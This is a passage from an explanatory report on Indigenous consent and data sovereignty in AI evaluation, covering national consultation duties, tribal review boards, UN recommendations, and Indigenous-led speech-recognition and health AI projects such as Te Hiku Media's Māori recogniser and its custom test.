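Much of this dispute is irrelevant to AI evaluation. Opponents of a veto worry that a small group could block a mine or a law that the wider public wants. But if a people refuses to let a company use its stories as test items, the company can still test its model on other material. A harder case is a health ministry that wants to check a diagnostic tool against Indigenous patients' records, because refusal could leave dangerous errors undetected. Anaya's approach would require weighing that risk against the effects of using the records.

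The closest international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). Under these principles, a company should look for ways its activities may harm human rights, prevent that harm where possible and help to remedy any that occurs. This would cover an AI test, but the principles are voluntary unless a national law adopts them.

### Duties to consult in four countries

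| Country | Main duty or framework | Does it reach a private company testing a model? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Governments must consult when a decision may harm Aboriginal or treaty rights | Only indirectly, through a government decision or contract | Courts, which can overturn the government's decision |
| Australia | No general duty to consult; a framework guides federal agencies on Indigenous data | No | Mainly the government itself |
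| New Zealand | The Crown has duties under the Treaty of Waitangi | Generally no, though a privacy code covers biometric systems | Courts in some cases; the Privacy Commissioner for the code |
| United States | Federal agencies consult tribal governments; tribes make their own research laws | Federal consultation, no; tribal law, in limited circumstances | Tribes can enforce their own laws and contracts |

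**Canada** has the strongest duty to consult. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the duty arises when a government knows of a proven or claimed Aboriginal right and is considering action that might harm it. The government must consult more thoroughly when the claim is strong and the possible harm is serious. The court also held that companies do not owe this duty, although a government may delegate some of the procedural work to them. A department that bought an AI system to manage fishing permits could therefore have to consult a First Nation, but the company that tested the system would not. In *Mikisew Cree* (2018), the court added that the duty does not apply to making legislation, so ministers can draft an AI bill without having to consult.

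A 2021 Act requires the federal government to make Canada's laws consistent with the UN Declaration, in consultation with Indigenous peoples. EMRIP reports that the plan for carrying out the Act includes Indigenous data sovereignty, and that a working group of all federal departments is pursuing it. A separate federal directive requires departments to test automated decision systems for bias before using them. These measures apply to government. The federal research ethics policy, which includes rules on community engagement, applies to institutions funded by the federal research agencies. Canada's first attempt at a general AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

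**Australia** makes broad commitments but backs few of them with duties. At an EMRIP panel on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Australia's representative said Indigenous peoples must be "active partners and decision makers" throughout the life of AI systems, according to an automatic UN transcript. The measures she listed were ethics principles, a national plan, an AI safety institute that would test systems, and a promised law giving online services a duty of care to their users. The promised law would bind companies most directly, but she described it as a duty to assess and reduce risks, with no specific role for Indigenous bodies. The government's Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data (2024) is addressed to federal agencies. In 2023, voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have created a permanent Indigenous body to advise Parliament and the government.

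In **New Zealand**, the Crown's duties come from the Treaty of Waitangi, which British representatives and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. Courts mostly enforce these duties where Parliament has written the Treaty into a statute. The Waitangi Tribunal hears claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, but not claims against software companies, and most of its recommendations are not binding. Māori data experts have designed a data governance model for the whole public service, but EMRIP relays a Māori organisation's complaint that government has put little of it into practice. According to the UN transcript, New Zealand's statement to the July 2026 panel was about economic growth and Māori businesses that use AI, and did not mention consent or data sovereignty.

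New Zealand has one rule that applies to private companies. The Privacy Commissioner's biometric code, in force since November 2025, requires an organisation to consider the cultural effects on Māori before it uses facial recognition or similar technology. EMRIP reports that supermarkets have introduced facial recognition and that some Māori have been misidentified. However, a company can comply without any Māori body's agreement, and the code does not cover a chatbot that handles only text.

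In the **United States**, an executive order from 2000 directs federal agencies to consult tribal governments on policies that substantially affect them, but states that it creates no right a tribe could enforce in court. The federal AI plan of July 2025 is likewise a list of tasks for agencies. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, told the July panel that neither Canada nor the United States had a central regulatory framework for Indigenous data sovereignty. According to the UN transcript, she said non-profits had filled the gap with standards that are not strictly binding.

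American tribes can also make their own laws. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* describes tribal digital sovereignty broadly, as covering a Native nation's authority over data, models, code, contracts and data centres. The United States recognises 575 tribes, and each could approach AI differently, so no single form or contract will satisfy them all.

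Government purchasing is probably the easiest way to extend public duties to private developers. A health department could refuse to buy a diagnostic tool until a Māori or First Nations body had approved how the developer tested it, and could write this requirement into the contract. The developer would then have a commercial reason to comply, and the department could enforce the terms. This would work for products sold to governments but not for a public chatbot that people use at home.

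### How a tribal research review board works

Tribal institutions have the clearest power to stop an evaluation. Many American tribes require researchers to get permission before working on their lands. According to *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data*, tribal councils, research review boards and federal agencies such as the Indian Health Service regulate such research. A tribal board considers what a study could do to the tribe as well as to individual participants.

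A researcher typically submits the study plan, the questions, the consent forms, a plan for storing and sharing the data, and evidence of local support. For an AI evaluation, a board would also need the prompts, the reference answers, the model names, and each company's terms for retaining users' inputs. Teachers College, Columbia University tells its researchers to find out whether an AI tool retains transcripts or trains on them, and whether any later use of the data needs community approval. Under its guidance, tribal approval is in addition to the university's own review.

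Tribal governments set up these boards and generally choose their members, who may include elders, health workers and researchers. Some tribes reserve the final decision for the council. Where a nation has no board, Teachers College suggests going to its leaders, its elders, its health or education department, or a community organisation that represents the people concerned.

According to *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, a report on outreach work in Arizona, tribes have the authority to approve or reject every component of research. They generally require regular progress reports and a signed agreement on who owns the data, and researchers need permission before they give a talk or submit an article. These conditions also apply to anonymised and combined data. In an AI evaluation, a tribe could allow interviews with teachers but remove all questions about ceremonies, forbid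 the use of a commercial transcription service, and later block a conference paper even if it reported only average scores.

A tribe can also refuse a whole field of research. The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, after discussions that deeply involved cultural leaders. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, respondents wanted further consultation with individuals, local chapters, regions, the Nation and cultural leaders. A moratorium on AI testing would have a similar legal basis. It could keep researchers out of schools and clinics on Navajo land, but it would not stop a company in California from testing its own model on Navajo history.

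Enforcement is harder away from tribal land. A tribe can bar a researcher from its territory, but elsewhere it must usually rely on a contract, a university's rules or a state or federal court. The Havasupai had to sue over the reuse of their blood samples. Arizona's university regents settled in 2010, paying 41 members of the tribe a total of $700,000 and returning the samples. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the tribe had a collective right over the research.

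The main precedent for private companies is *Montana v. United States* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court held that tribes generally have no civil authority over outsiders on land that outsiders own within a reservation. The court made exceptions for outsiders who make agreements with the tribe or its members, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's government, economy, health or welfare. A developer that signs a contract to test a tutoring system in a tribal school would probably come under tribal authority. An online contract with one rater who lives on a reservation is a much weaker basis for that authority, because courts have since focused on what outsiders do on the reservation.

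### Who approves research with people who live elsewhere?

About 71 per cent of tribal citizens live outside the area where their tribe's authority is clearest, according to *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). (The higher figure from Carroll and colleagues also counts people not enrolled in any tribe.) This is partly because federal policy moved people off tribal lands and into cities during the twentieth century.

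The workshop took place online in three sessions in March and April 2021, but its results did not appear until August 2026. Thirty-six people attended at least one session. They had worked with Native communities in fields such as genetics, bioethics, law and public policy. The organisers identified themes from notes and recordings, and asked attendees to check the summaries.

The main theme was solidarity: a tribe has a duty to care for its members wherever they live, and researchers should respect this duty. Attendees argued that individual consent isn't enough, because one person's decision to take part in genetic research can expose information about the whole group. One compared taking samples from tribal citizens off the reservation to taking data from another country's people. Another proposed that a tribal council should publish its position on a study and let members in cities decide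 for themselves. The first suggestion would let a tribe block a study that the second would leave to individuals, and Beans and colleagues do not report an agreed answer.

Workshop attendees made suggestions for tribes, universities and the federal government. Tribes could sign agreements that let urban Native organisations or community advisory boards review research on their behalf. Universities could list the tribes they have agreements with on their application forms, and require a community engagement plan from anyone who wants to work with a tribe not on the list. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, could intervene when researchers collect data without tribal approval. These suggestions came from a small invited group at a workshop that was not about AI, and the workshop did not test any of them.

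Online AI tests make the problem worse. Suppose a company pays 100 Native American raters through a crowdwork platform, and they belong to 30 tribes. On the strictest view from the workshop, the company would need 30 approvals. It may not know which tribes to ask, because platforms tend to record broad ethnic categories rather than tribal citizenship. It could ask raters for their tribe, but that would mean collecting more sensitive information about the people it is trying to protect. Federal rules on human research often would not apply, because the company is spending its own money and can say it is studying a chatbot rather than the raters.

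However, a person's rating of a chatbot's answer reveals little about anyone else, whereas a DNA sample reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to give one. The risk to the group comes from what the test items disclose and what the company later claims about the results. It would therefore make sense to base approval on the subject of the test rather than where the raters live. A test about Navajo ceremonies should need the Navajo Nation's agreement even if every rater lives in Chicago. No single tribe could approve a test of whether a chatbot insults Native Americans in general, so the best available arrangement may be review by an urban Native organisation, together with each rater's consent. The company should then present the results as the views of 100 people, not of 30 tribes.

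This approach requires less than some attendees wanted, and it would not help much with raters abroad. Saami raters in Sweden and Maya raters in Mexico have no American-style tribal review board, and an organisation in Seattle could not speak for them.

### What UN bodies asked for in 2025 and 2026

UN bodies have gone further than any of the four governments in applying Indigenous rights to AI, but they cannot compel companies to act. EMRIP's 2025 study formally advises both states and private companies. EMRIP says companies should recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data about them or collected from them, and should follow Indigenous rules on its use, including in generative AI. Companies should apply a people's own data framework where one exists, and otherwise start from the CARE principles. EMRIP also wants states to hold AI producers and users accountable for violating intellectual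 property rights. It concedes that many states have yet to put free, prior and informed consent into national law. A draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Council (2025) merely took note of the study.

The study focuses on data and contains little about testing, but one of its examples shows why testing matters. A submission to EMRIP described how India's programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities because it did not account for collective ownership. A test that compared the digital records with the paper ones might have found no errors, so someone would have had to check whether the form could record land that belonged to a whole community.

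In 2025 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues recommended that UN bodies working on AI include Indigenous peoples in their processes, and offered to help find experts. In 2026 it urged states and everyone else involved to include a dedicated section on Indigenous peoples in every framework for developing or deploying AI. A study by its former chair, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, warned that drones, satellites and mapping tools can expose the location of sacred sites if their operators do not consult first, according to Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026). People who test such tools would face the same problem, because they would need to know where a sacred site is to check whether a model can find it.

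Speakers at the July 2026 panel disagreed less about principles than about how to apply them. Maren Storslett of the Saami Parliament in Norway said that consent should cover the entire life of an AI system. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus (*EMRIP19*, 2026) objected to companies treating a click on their terms of service as consent, because many people cannot read or understand the terms and because decisions about collective knowledge belong to the community. The same objection applies to crowdwork platforms, where raters usually accept the terms with a click. The global alliance of national human rights institutions called for impact assessments that explicitly cover Indigenous rights, and for ways to challenge decisions and obtain redress. Arista, who has worked on several Indigenous data projects, warned that there was little agreement on what "data sovereignty" meant. The speakers'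 remarks are in the UN transcript.

UNESCO's main statement on AI is still its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that its member states adopted in 2021. A Russian legal scholar on the panel suggested it as a starting point for stricter rules on sensitive Indigenous knowledge. He also called for a new international plan and a way to file complaints about violations involving AI.

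The proposal most relevant to evaluation came from Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, two researchers at the United Nations University, which summarises their argument in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026). In a September 2026 article for a UN magazine, they asked for consent to cover the evaluation and revision of AI systems as well as their design. They also want Indigenous people to be decision-makers on the bodies that set standards, audit systems and decide what kinds of AI are acceptable in Indigenous contexts. This would give communities a say in which harms to evaluate and how to interpret the results, decisions that most of the laws in the four countries leave to the developer. The article gives the researchers' own views, not the university's, and does not explain who would choose the Indigenous members or what would happen if a company rejected their findings.

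## How have Indigenous-led and co-designed projects built and tested AI?

An Indigenous organisation that builds its own AI can make these decisions without waiting for a law. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the Kaitiakitanga licence, has done so with speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text. It collected the recordings, trained the model and wrote the test, and it decides when each new version is fit to release. Projects in Australia and Alaska have shared control with a technology company, a national science agency or universities, and have published far less about how well their systems work.

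### Te Hiku Media's ten-day collection

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand and has ties to the region's five iwi (tribes), according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. Its AI work grew out of its radio archive. In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article for the chip maker NVIDIA, Lee describes a 2013 meeting at which elders agreed that the recordings should go online for the community. Te Hiku built its own platform for the recordings because the big global platforms required it to sign over certain rights. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. Staff could not transcribe it all by hand, so they set out to automate transcription. A government fund paid for the project and a local company, Dragonfly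 Data Science, helped with the technology, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

Training a speech recogniser requires recordings paired with the correct text. Te Hiku's staff first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud, but this produced too little speech, and they also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In 2018 they appealed to the public, contacting every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offering $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). One educator recorded 4,000 phrases. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, averaging about five seconds each.

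*Indigenous ASR* (2020), by two of Te Hiku's leaders, Mahelona and Jones, puts the total at more than 300 hours. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a later paper by Te Hiku staff Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, gives nearly 400 hours for the campaign, possibly because people kept contributing after the contest.

Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would look after the recordings as their guardian. Its licence allowed only uses that benefit Māori. The work also had collective backing. The elders had supported it beforehand, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge the continuing support of the five iwi and their trustees. The collection went quickly in large part because Te Hiku had been recording local speakers since 1990, so people already knew the organisation they were being asked to trust. A newcomer who copied the contest and the prize might collect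 much less.

### How word error rate works

Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a reference transcript that a person has checked, and count the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). The formula is:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference

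Suppose the reference is "the old people told us to listen to the river" and the machine writes "the old people sold us all to listen to river". It has substituted "sold" for "told", inserted "all" and deleted the second "the", which makes three errors in ten words, or a word error rate of 30 per cent. The formula counts these errors equally, even though the missing "the" is harmless and "sold" changes the old people's advice into a betrayal.

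People often report accuracy instead, which is 100 per cent minus the word error rate. This is slightly misleading because a system that inserts enough extra words can have an error rate above 100 per cent.

### Where the 92 per cent figure comes from

The best-known accuracy figures for Te Hiku's recogniser are 92 per cent for te reo Māori (the Māori language) and 82 per cent for speech that mixes te reo and English. Lee reported them in an article for NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, without naming the test. Other outlets have repeated the figures, including Telkom University in *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

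Te Hiku's own papers report a slightly lower accuracy and explain the figure much better. On a test that the organisation built, the word error rate fell from 27 per cent for the first version to 10 per cent, which corresponds to 90 per cent accuracy. The two-point difference could be due to a different model or a different set of recordings.

The choice of test recordings can greatly affect the error rate. *Kōrero Māori*, a University of Cambridge abstract for a talk about the project, gives the early recogniser an error rate of 14 per cent, about half the 27 per cent in the later papers. If both describe roughly the same model, the earlier test was probably much easier. The 10 per cent figure is therefore better to cite, together with the name of the test.

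### A test built for Māori speech

Duncan and colleagues built that test, Te Taumata, after examining FLEURS, a widely used multilingual speech test, and marking its Māori section as they would a student's work. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences. Only four of the Māori examples mention Māori people, and all four concern their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. The Māori section appears to have only four speakers, two of whom have poor pronunciation.

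Some of the readers also misread their sentences. In the example Duncan and colleagues give, the reader gets five of the first fifteen words wrong. A recogniser that wrote down exactly what the reader said would still have a 33 per cent error rate on those fifteen words, because the scoring compares its transcript with the sentence the reader was supposed to read.

Companies still use FLEURS to advertise their products. ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, reports a word error rate of 15.6 per cent for Māori on FLEURS, against 36.5 per cent for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, and claims the lowest rate in the industry. The comparison may be fair for translated encyclopaedia sentences read aloud, which is what FLEURS tests, but it is a poor guide to how well either product would transcribe two elders talking over each other.

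Te Taumata contains almost 90,000 words from 37 speakers, mostly in interviews and conversation, with interruptions and one-word replies. Duncan and colleagues divided it into smaller tests. The test they consider most important, Native Sound, uses recordings of four people born before 1930 who grew up with little English at home. Others cover younger first-language speakers, second-language learners, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript.

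Dividing the test this way let the team choose what to improve. As the recogniser improved on Native Sound, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. The team accepted this loss because restoring the sound of native speakers was the community's priority. The recogniser also got steadily worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the project was making the recogniser worse.

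Te Taumata has weaknesses too. It favours the dialects of the far north, and men provide most of the bilingual speech because the recordings come from gatherings where the speakers are usually men. Te Hiku built the model, wrote the test and reported the score. It keeps the test private to protect the community's control of it, although other groups working on Māori speech can ask to collaborate. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a useful outside check, in which a sound archive is trying the transcriber on other dialects and on recordings of varying quality.

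### Why Te Hiku held back a model with a better score

A lower error rate can hide a serious fault. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Te Hiku's speech recogniser that tended to lose text when the speaker changed. To test for the problem, Te Hiku's language specialists assembled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker. The engineers then trained a new version on extra examples, made by joining recordings of different people. The new version largely fixed the fault and had a lower overall error rate.

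When the specialists read the transcripts, they found that the new version had stopped handling a local pronunciation reliably. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although everyone spells it with "wh". The new version sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can mark tense.

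The team was willing to release a model that mixed up *ko* and *kua*, because the result was still grammatical and unlikely to upset anyone, but not one that failed on the dialect of the five iwi it answers to. Word error rate also separates the two faults, but for reasons unrelated to the team's: "haka mua" counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, while *ko* for *kua* counts as one.

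Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write "h" for every "h" sound. The engineers added about 90 hours from the community recordings, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further, so in this case the delay did not reduce accuracy.

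Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers review each version of a model and then meet to discuss it. If the specialists think it is not ready, it goes back for more work. Nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous. The review process gives people with local knowledge real power over release. It also depends on a handful of people, and Leoni and colleagues do not explain what happens when the specialists disagree.

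Word error rate also ignores anything in speech that is not a word, so a transcript that left out every silence could still have an error rate of zero. Rodriguez Louro (2026), in *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*, points out that in places such as Wadeye, in Australia's Northern Territory, a long silence can be part of what a person is communicating.

The measure also cannot show whether speakers want the tool. Te Hiku says that its community asked for captions and for transcripts of the archive, but people who want a tool may not want a bad one. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* that 50 per cent accuracy was unacceptable for te reo, and that knowingly harming a language can be worse than doing nothing.

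### Te Hiku's work since the first recogniser

Te Hiku uses its models in Kaituhi, an online transcription service, and has released Rongo, a pronunciation app. Its training data has grown from about 400 hours to 5,000. Its current type of model has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper. Te Hiku trained its models on eight NVIDIA chips in its own building, so a small organisation can run a model of this size on its own machines.

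Te Hiku's main programme, Papa Reo, has funding for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. RNZ has agreed to supply archive recordings for the work. Te Hiku has also worked with academics on automatic marking. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared the marks of trained people with those of Arero, a platform that scores pronunciation, using recordings of 304 people giving a *pepeha*, a short formulaic speech. Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people of southeastern Canada have started similar speech projects.

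A university can also build a model and then hand over control. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, developed a synthetic Māori voice that speaks in the manner of the Waikato and Maniapoto iwi. He has not released it publicly. Telkom University reports that he is discussing its future with three iwi because, in his words, "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them". A company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the iwi would also need to find a way to keep the voice running.

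### Google and Australian Aboriginal English

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Google kept most of the control over the technology. Around 80 per cent of First Nations people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, such as *dardy*, a word for "good" borrowed from the Nyungar language. Google funds the project and set its goal of improving speech recognition for these speakers. The University of Western Australia provides linguists who already had relationships with Aboriginal communities.

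Aboriginal people have considerable influence over how the project collects speech. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar woman and native speaker of Aboriginal English, is a project leader and co-author, and all the fieldworkers are First Nations people. Participants can record at home. They talk about pictures, designed by an Indigenous-owned firm, of everyday subjects such as fishing, sport and visiting family. In earlier research Collard and Celeste Rodríguez Louro used yarning, an open-ended form of conversation and storytelling, but it brought out accounts of dispossession and suicide that they did not want a technology company to have. An Indigenous team also checks the recordings and removes sensitive material. These precautions probably make the recordings less representative of how people speak about painful subjects, which could matter if a hospital or court later used the technology.

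Aboriginal influence over contracts and ownership is weaker. An advisory committee of Aboriginal scholars meets every three months to give feedback, but the paper mentions no power to stop the work. The university negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in which the parties "acknowledge that Australian protocols may be relevant" and promise to agree later how far they apply, which commits Google to little more than a discussion. Google will own any models it builds, and the university will own the recordings. The researchers expect to make the recordings openly available, subject to the committee's advice, after which the university will find it much harder to control their use.

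Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the project did not come from the community and that this limits self-determination. American companies set a precedent in the 1970s and 1980s, when they used participatory design to make better office products at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues note that this did not have to benefit the participants. Aboriginal English speakers may well benefit from better speech recognition, but Google would benefit too, and it alone would own the resulting models.

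The project had to rethink word error rate because Aboriginal English has no standard spelling. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are both accepted names for the same people and Country in the Sydney region, yet the usual formula would count one as an error if the reference transcript contained the other. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words does not solve the problem. Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" gets one letter in seven wrong, an error rate of 14 per cent. Leaving the last letter off "Kukatja" gives the same rate, but "Kukatj" is an unrelated language thousands of kilometres away. The team therefore plans to build a list of accepted spellings into the scoring and to interview Aboriginal people about what they value in a transcript.

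The 2025 paper reports no accuracy results. AAP reported in *Google researchers team to teach AI Aboriginal English* that Google expected to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026 but might need longer.

Hutchinson and colleagues also say that little research existed on whether speakers wanted this technology, and that some might prefer to use standard English with machines. Later interviews suggest that at least some do want it. In Rodriguez Louro's *‘We gotta act white’* (2025), speakers hoped the technology would improve. They described putting on a "professional white voice" to make a phone call at home, and some blamed their own intelligence when a device failed. The article does not give the number of interviewees, and their hope for better technology does not settle who should own the models behind it.

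### CSIRO's consultation on AI in health

*Artificial intelligence for healthcare in Australian Indigenous communities* (Goodman, Shinners and Mahoney, 2025) describes a project in which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spent 24 months building relationships with leaders in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health and did not build an AI system. Two Aboriginal scientists at CSIRO, Andrew Goodman and Ray Mahoney, began the project in 2023, and a CSIRO Indigenous research grant paid for it. Partner organisations, including Aboriginal-run health services, reviewed the proposal locally and wrote letters of support.

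The team held four workshops between November 2023 and May 2025 with a total of 53 executives, clinicians, researchers, administrators and IT staff. Patients and the wider community were outside the project's scope. Participants discussed AI in small groups, compared their views and ranked their priorities. They could also comment anonymously online. The team sent each partner a summary to challenge or endorse, and partners approved the final report.

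Participants had three main concerns: whether people understood AI and whether it suited their culture, who would control the data, and whether Indigenous organisations would be involved from the start. Many of their contributions were questions, such as "Can you teach it culture?" Others wanted to know who would correct wrong information once an AI system had used it. One asked, "How long do we wait?" because they worried that others would use AI on Indigenous organisations' behalf while those organisations waited for good policies.

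The project had Aboriginal leaders, but the report describes its method as consultation. CSIRO holds the copyright, although the partners are co-authors. The recommendations, such as paying Indigenous organisations to look after health data, are not binding. The analysis deliberately focused on enthusiasm and opportunities to counter research that dwells on Indigenous disadvantage, but this makes the report weaker evidence on whether participants would rather do without AI. The project produced an agreed agenda, and a later project would have to test whether following it leads to better tools.

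### Medical flights in Alaska

The Alaska Native project concerns when to fly patients from village clinics to a hospital, and people can die if that decision is wrong. Over 80 per cent of Alaska's communities have no road connection, so seriously ill patients must travel by air, but flights are scarce, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article by Rice, Rasmus and colleagues in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a plan for a model that would estimate when a flight is appropriate.

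Researchers from Stanford University, the University of Alaska Fairbanks and Tribal health organisations run the project with US government funding. They plan to link decades of health records to each patient's outcome, and to interview hospital doctors and village health workers about how they make decisions. A community advisory board will give guidance and help interpret the findings. The researchers intend to judge the model partly by comparing its recommendations with patients' outcomes.

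This gives the project a firmer measure of success than a cultural evaluation usually has, but comparing outcomes can still be misleading. Doctors tend to send the sickest patients by air, so patients who flew may die more often even if the flights helped them. The first stage also seeks clinicians' views, while interviews with the wider patient population come in a second project. Patients might care about things the records omit, such as how far a flight would take them from their families.

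The second project will also use Alaska's health records to test heart disease and cancer models made elsewhere. If they perform badly or unfairly, the team will adapt them or recommend that the health system build its own. The project will also set up a body to advise on AI governance.

The article reports no test results and does not specify who would own the flight model. However, Alaska Native people govern the health system that holds the records and manages the flights. If the model performed badly, the health system could decline to use it, whereas Aboriginal English speakers have no comparable control over Google's products.

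| Project | Who began it | Who decides | How it judges success | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, with elders' support | Te Hiku's staff; language specialists can delay a release | Error rates on its own test, and expert reading of transcripts | Te Hiku is guardian of the tools and recordings; contributors still own their audio |
| Aboriginal English | Google, which set the goal and pays | Google and the university, with an advisory committee | Planned: adjusted error rates and interviews | Google owns the models; the university owns the recordings |
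| CSIRO | Two Aboriginal scientists at the agency | The project team; partners approved the report | An agreed set of priorities | CSIRO holds copyright in the report |
| Alaska Native health | Universities and Tribal health organisations | The research team, with a community advisory board | Planned: comparison with patient outcomes | Model: not specified; the Tribal health system holds the records |

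Te Hiku's is the only one of these four projects with published accuracy results in the table, so we cannot conclude from them that more Indigenous control produces more accurate AI. Te Hiku also had an archive, an audience and trained staff that the others lacked. Still, it is an Indigenous organisation that built a working recogniser and set its own standard for releasing it.

### What 17 researchers said about process

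In 2024 Ned Cooper, Courtney Heldreth and Ben Hutchinson published interviews with 17 researchers who worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. Their paper, *"It's how you do things that matters"*, recommends that developers focus more on how they work with a community than on the dataset or model they produce. On this view, a project can deliver an accurate tool and still fail the people it was meant for, perhaps by damaging the trust that the next project will need.

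Cooper and Hutchinson later co-wrote the paper on Aboriginal English, which applies some of these lessons. Google sought out linguists with established relationships instead of trying to build new ones, and Collard and Rodríguez Louro have been in almost daily contact since 2018. Te Hiku's ten-day collection similarly drew on decades of local broadcasting. But Google started the Aboriginal English project, so its partners could improve almost every step of the data collection without being able to choose a different goal.

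The interviews show what experienced researchers think, and all of them concerned work in Australia. They do not survey communities, whose members might care more about the finished tool than researchers suppose. They also leave evaluators with a practical problem, because an account of a relationship takes pages and is hard to compare with other accounts, while a developer can report an error rate in one line.

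### Abundant Intelligences and the meaning of intelligence

The projects described so far all accept the usual idea of what an AI system is for, such as transcribing speech or predicting an outcome. Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme based at Concordia University in Montreal, questions that idea. Jason Edward Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez set out the programme's case in a 2024 article in *AI & Society*, arguing that AI's biases come partly from a narrow Western picture of intelligence as the rational problem-solving of an individual mind, and that better data alone will not remove them. Many Indigenous traditions instead understand intelligence through relationships among people, other living things and places. The programme aims to design AI based on such understandings.

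A conventional test of a Māori transcription tool measures how many words it gets wrong. A relational test might measure whether young people who use the tool spend more time listening to their elders' recordings, or stop visiting the elders because the transcripts are enough. Two tools with the same error rate could have opposite effects, and detecting those effects would take months of observation.

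Sceptics can reply that bad data is enough to explain many failures. The eye-screening tool that misread Aboriginal patients needed more varied images, which was clear without redefining intelligence. Indigenous peoples also don't share a single idea of intelligence, so a design that draws on Blackfoot thought may mean little to Māori. The programme partly addresses this second objection by working through regional research groups, each with its own communities and traditions.

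Its output so far has been mostly theory, workshops, artistic work and support for Indigenous researchers. The 2024 article presents an argument and a research agenda but no tested system. An evaluator applying its ideas to a chatbot would still have to work out, with a particular community, which relationships matter and how to tell whether the chatbot is helping or harming those relationships.

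## What do community members find when they audit AI systems?

Community members who examine AI outputs find plain mistakes and also object to things a fact-checker would pass, such as what a picture implies or whose account of an event a chatbot gives. The evidence comes from small workshops and from researchers' readings of AI text about their own peoples. The most detailed Indigenous example is the Oʻahu study in which Zhao and colleagues showed teachers the pineapple puzzle. The team set out to build a general auditing tool for Hawaiʻi's teachers but concluded that such a tool would be a mistake.

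### The Oʻahu workshops

Hawaiʻi's public schools have been required to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, and the state now also encourages teachers to use AI. A teacher short of time may therefore ask a chatbot for a lesson on a culture it handles badly. In March 2025, Zhao and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools, one of which has a Hawaiian immersion programme. The teachers included Native Hawaiians, other long-term residents and recent arrivals from the US mainland.

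All but one of the participants had already used AI, 15 had used it for teaching, and about 40 per cent had used it for work involving Hawaiian culture, such as translating material. Half remembered an output that clashed with the history or perspectives they had learned or wanted to teach.

Each workshop opened with a short presentation on AI's uses and biases. The teachers then discussed their own concerns, looked at three kinds of output from ChatGPT and Gemini, and designed tools for catching problems. The first two groups sketched as many ideas as they could in eight to ten minutes. The other two groups chose from those ideas and drew storyboards of a teacher using the tool.

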